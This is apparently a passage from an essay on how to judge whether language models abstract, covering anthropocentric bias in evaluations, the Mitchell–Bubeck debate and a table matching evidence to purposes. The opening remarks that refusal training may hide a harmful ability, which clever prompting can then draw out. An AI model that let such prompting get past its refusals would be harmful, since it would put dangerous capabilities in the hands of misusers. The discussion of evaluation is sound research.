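The evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test and scores the rest. If a model declines to answer 200 of 1,000 sums and gets 760 of the other 800 right, its ordinary accuracy is 76 per cent, but its accuracy on the sums it attempts is 95 per cent. The second figure is useful for assessing harmful abilities, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests may make it attempt them less often without removing the ability. A clever prompt may then elicit that ability. But if a model attempts only ten of the 1,000 questions, ten right answers are weak evidence of a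 general ability.

The analysis does not require a particular mechanism, because any two systems that behave alike under all conditions get the same result from the test. The full addition table changes its answer when a number changes and keeps it when the wording changes, so it counts as able to add numbers from 0 to 99. Similarly, on this analysis, a person who had memorised every Ming vase in existence could detect forgeries, and one who had memorised only the vases at a particular auction house could detect them there but not elsewhere. The analysis also allows that behaviour may not determine which explanation of an output is best, in which case an evaluator may have to intervene on internal states.

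The conversation machine would also pass, since its replies depend on what the interrogator types. Block grants that it can converse for an hour and denies only that this capacity is intelligence. Similarly, people who argue about whether a model "can abstract" may agree about its abilities and disagree only about whether abstraction is an ability or a way of producing one.

### Mechanisms that differ from the human one

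Abstraction could require a particular kind of mechanism without requiring a human one. Millière and Rathkopf warn against *anthropocentric bias*, which is judging language models by human standards without good reason. One form, *auxiliary oversight*, is assuming that a failed test always means the model lacks the competence. For example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When the prompt included a few examples, the models did as well as people or better, even with deeper nesting.

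Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give a similar reason for caution about Ullman's altered false-belief stories. In one, a bag labelled "chocolate" is transparent, so a person can see that it contains popcorn, but GPT-3.5 failed to take this into account. Pi and colleagues later found that spelling out what such details imply, for instance that people can see into a transparent bag, removed many of the models' errors on these stories. Some of the errors therefore came from missing knowledge about bags rather than an inability to represent beliefs.

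The other form of bias is mechanistic chauvinism, which takes any difference from the human method as evidence that a model's method is not general. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding uses a rough estimate, which may be too inaccurate for some sums. That would be a good reason to call the method less than general, but the fact that schools teach a different method is not.

Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that models should be judged against human thought, because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and because models learn from human text. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for rather than a list of requirements that a model must meet in full.

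#### The case for humanlike abstractions

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute worked on the ConceptARC study, in which o3 gave a rule that missed the intended concept for over a quarter of the grids it got right. She told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems. This leaves open whether the reason must be a human one, so the case for humanlike abstractions needs a further argument about the people who rely on the system.

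Those people have to predict what the system will do with a new case, and they will tend to assume that it groups cases as they do. If a system removes the top and bottom objects from a grid, anyone can predict what it will do with the next grid. If it removes the first two shapes in a list sorted by size and colour number, it will do what people expect for a while and then, without warning, do something else. That can do more harm when people depend on the system more.

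This is compatible with Millière and Rathkopf's argument, because they set aside whether models *should* have humanlike capacities and ask only how to assess the capacities models have. A model can be competent by an unfamiliar method and still be hard to supervise. The case for humanlike abstractions is weaker where people can learn the unfamiliar method. A user who knows about Claude's two paths can check for answers that are off by ten, even though no person adds that way. Humanlike abstractions are most valuable to users who have no time to study the system or no access to an explanation of how it works.

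### Bubeck and Mitchell on results and reasons

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that he aims to build models that solve important problems and speed up research. He finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than to discount their abilities because of how they work.

Mitchell does not think the mechanism always matters. Her example is AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which seems to work even though it relies on complex statistical associations that nobody has identified. She is more concerned about uses where nobody can readily verify the answers.

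Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which only 50 are correct, and a proof-checking program finds those 50. The user gains 50 proofs and loses some computing time, whatever the model's method was. Suppose another model answers 1,000 questions whose answers nobody can check, and it has been right 95 per cent of the time on other questions. If that rate holds, about 50 of the new answers are wrong, and the user can't tell which. The user also needs a reason to think the rate holds for the new questions. Knowing the model's method could provide one, as could a close resemblance between the old questions and the new.

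Bubeck's position is therefore strong for mathematics and programming, where answers are often easy to check. It is weaker elsewhere, because a claim about what a model can do usually covers cases that nobody has tried. Mitchell's demand also has a limit, since a sound method does not guarantee a right answer. For example, a device that uses column addition but sometimes misreads a digit will get some sums wrong. Users need to know how often this happens, and they can find out only by checking the device's results.

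### A guide by purpose

How much to require of a model depends on what someone will do with the claim. The first three examples in the table use invented figures and concern a model that reads invoices and approves payments. The last is based on the experiments with Llama3-70B.

| Purpose | Sense of abstraction needed | Evidence that would suffice | How to word the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use within the tested range | Behavioural; any mechanism will do | Scores on enough new cases from the same source as the real ones, with the same prompt and tools, and separate figures for important groups of cases | "On new invoices from these suppliers, the model gave the right total in 98 per cent of 1,000 cases." |
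| Use beyond the tested range | Behavioural, across a stated change in the cases, with a reason to expect it to continue | Steady scores as cases become less familiar, including cases where known shortcuts give wrong answers; and either a close resemblance to the new cases or interventions that find the same method at work throughout | "Accuracy stayed at 98 per cent on invoices of 10 to 80 lines. We expect similar accuracy at 100 lines but have not tested it." |
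| Safety assurance | Internal, for the relation on which safe behaviour depends | Behavioural tests, interventions with the predicted effect, a search for other routes to the same output, and a safeguard outside the model | "We found no wrongful approvals in 3,000 tests. Changing the state for 'unknown payee' changed the decision as predicted in 99 per cent of trials. A separate program blocks unknown payees." |
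| Claims about cognition | Internal, together with a theory of what the state must do to count as a concept or as reasoning | Interventions across varied tasks, tests of rival mechanisms, and comparisons with people under matched conditions | "The model uses a state that represents 'the third item repeats the first'. Whether that is a concept depends on the theory of concepts." |

Within the tested range, the full addition table works as well as column addition and may be faster. But the range can change without anyone noticing, for instance when a new supplier sends invoices in another currency. The claim should therefore state the range, so that users can tell when it no longer applies.

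Safety assurance needs more than behavioural evidence, mainly because some failures are too rare to find by testing. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With 3,000 tests, that limit is one failure in 1,000 cases. A limit of one in a million would require about three million tests, all drawn from the conditions of real use. Evidence about the mechanism can narrow the search by suggesting which inputs would cause a failure. For large models such evidence is still partial, so the table also lists a safeguard that does not depend on the model as a requirement. Where a safeguard can catch every serious failure by itself, as a proof checker catches every invalid proof, safety can be assured without any claim about abstraction.

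Claims about cognition are the hardest to support, because they need construct validity as well as a mechanism. A researcher who finds that a model has an internal state for repeated items still has to argue that using this state counts as what psychologists call abstraction, and psychologists do not all define the term the same way.

Evidence that is good enough for one purpose may not be much use for another. For example, the swaps in Llama3-70B support a narrow claim about an internal state, but a company could not use them to estimate how often the model would misread its invoices.
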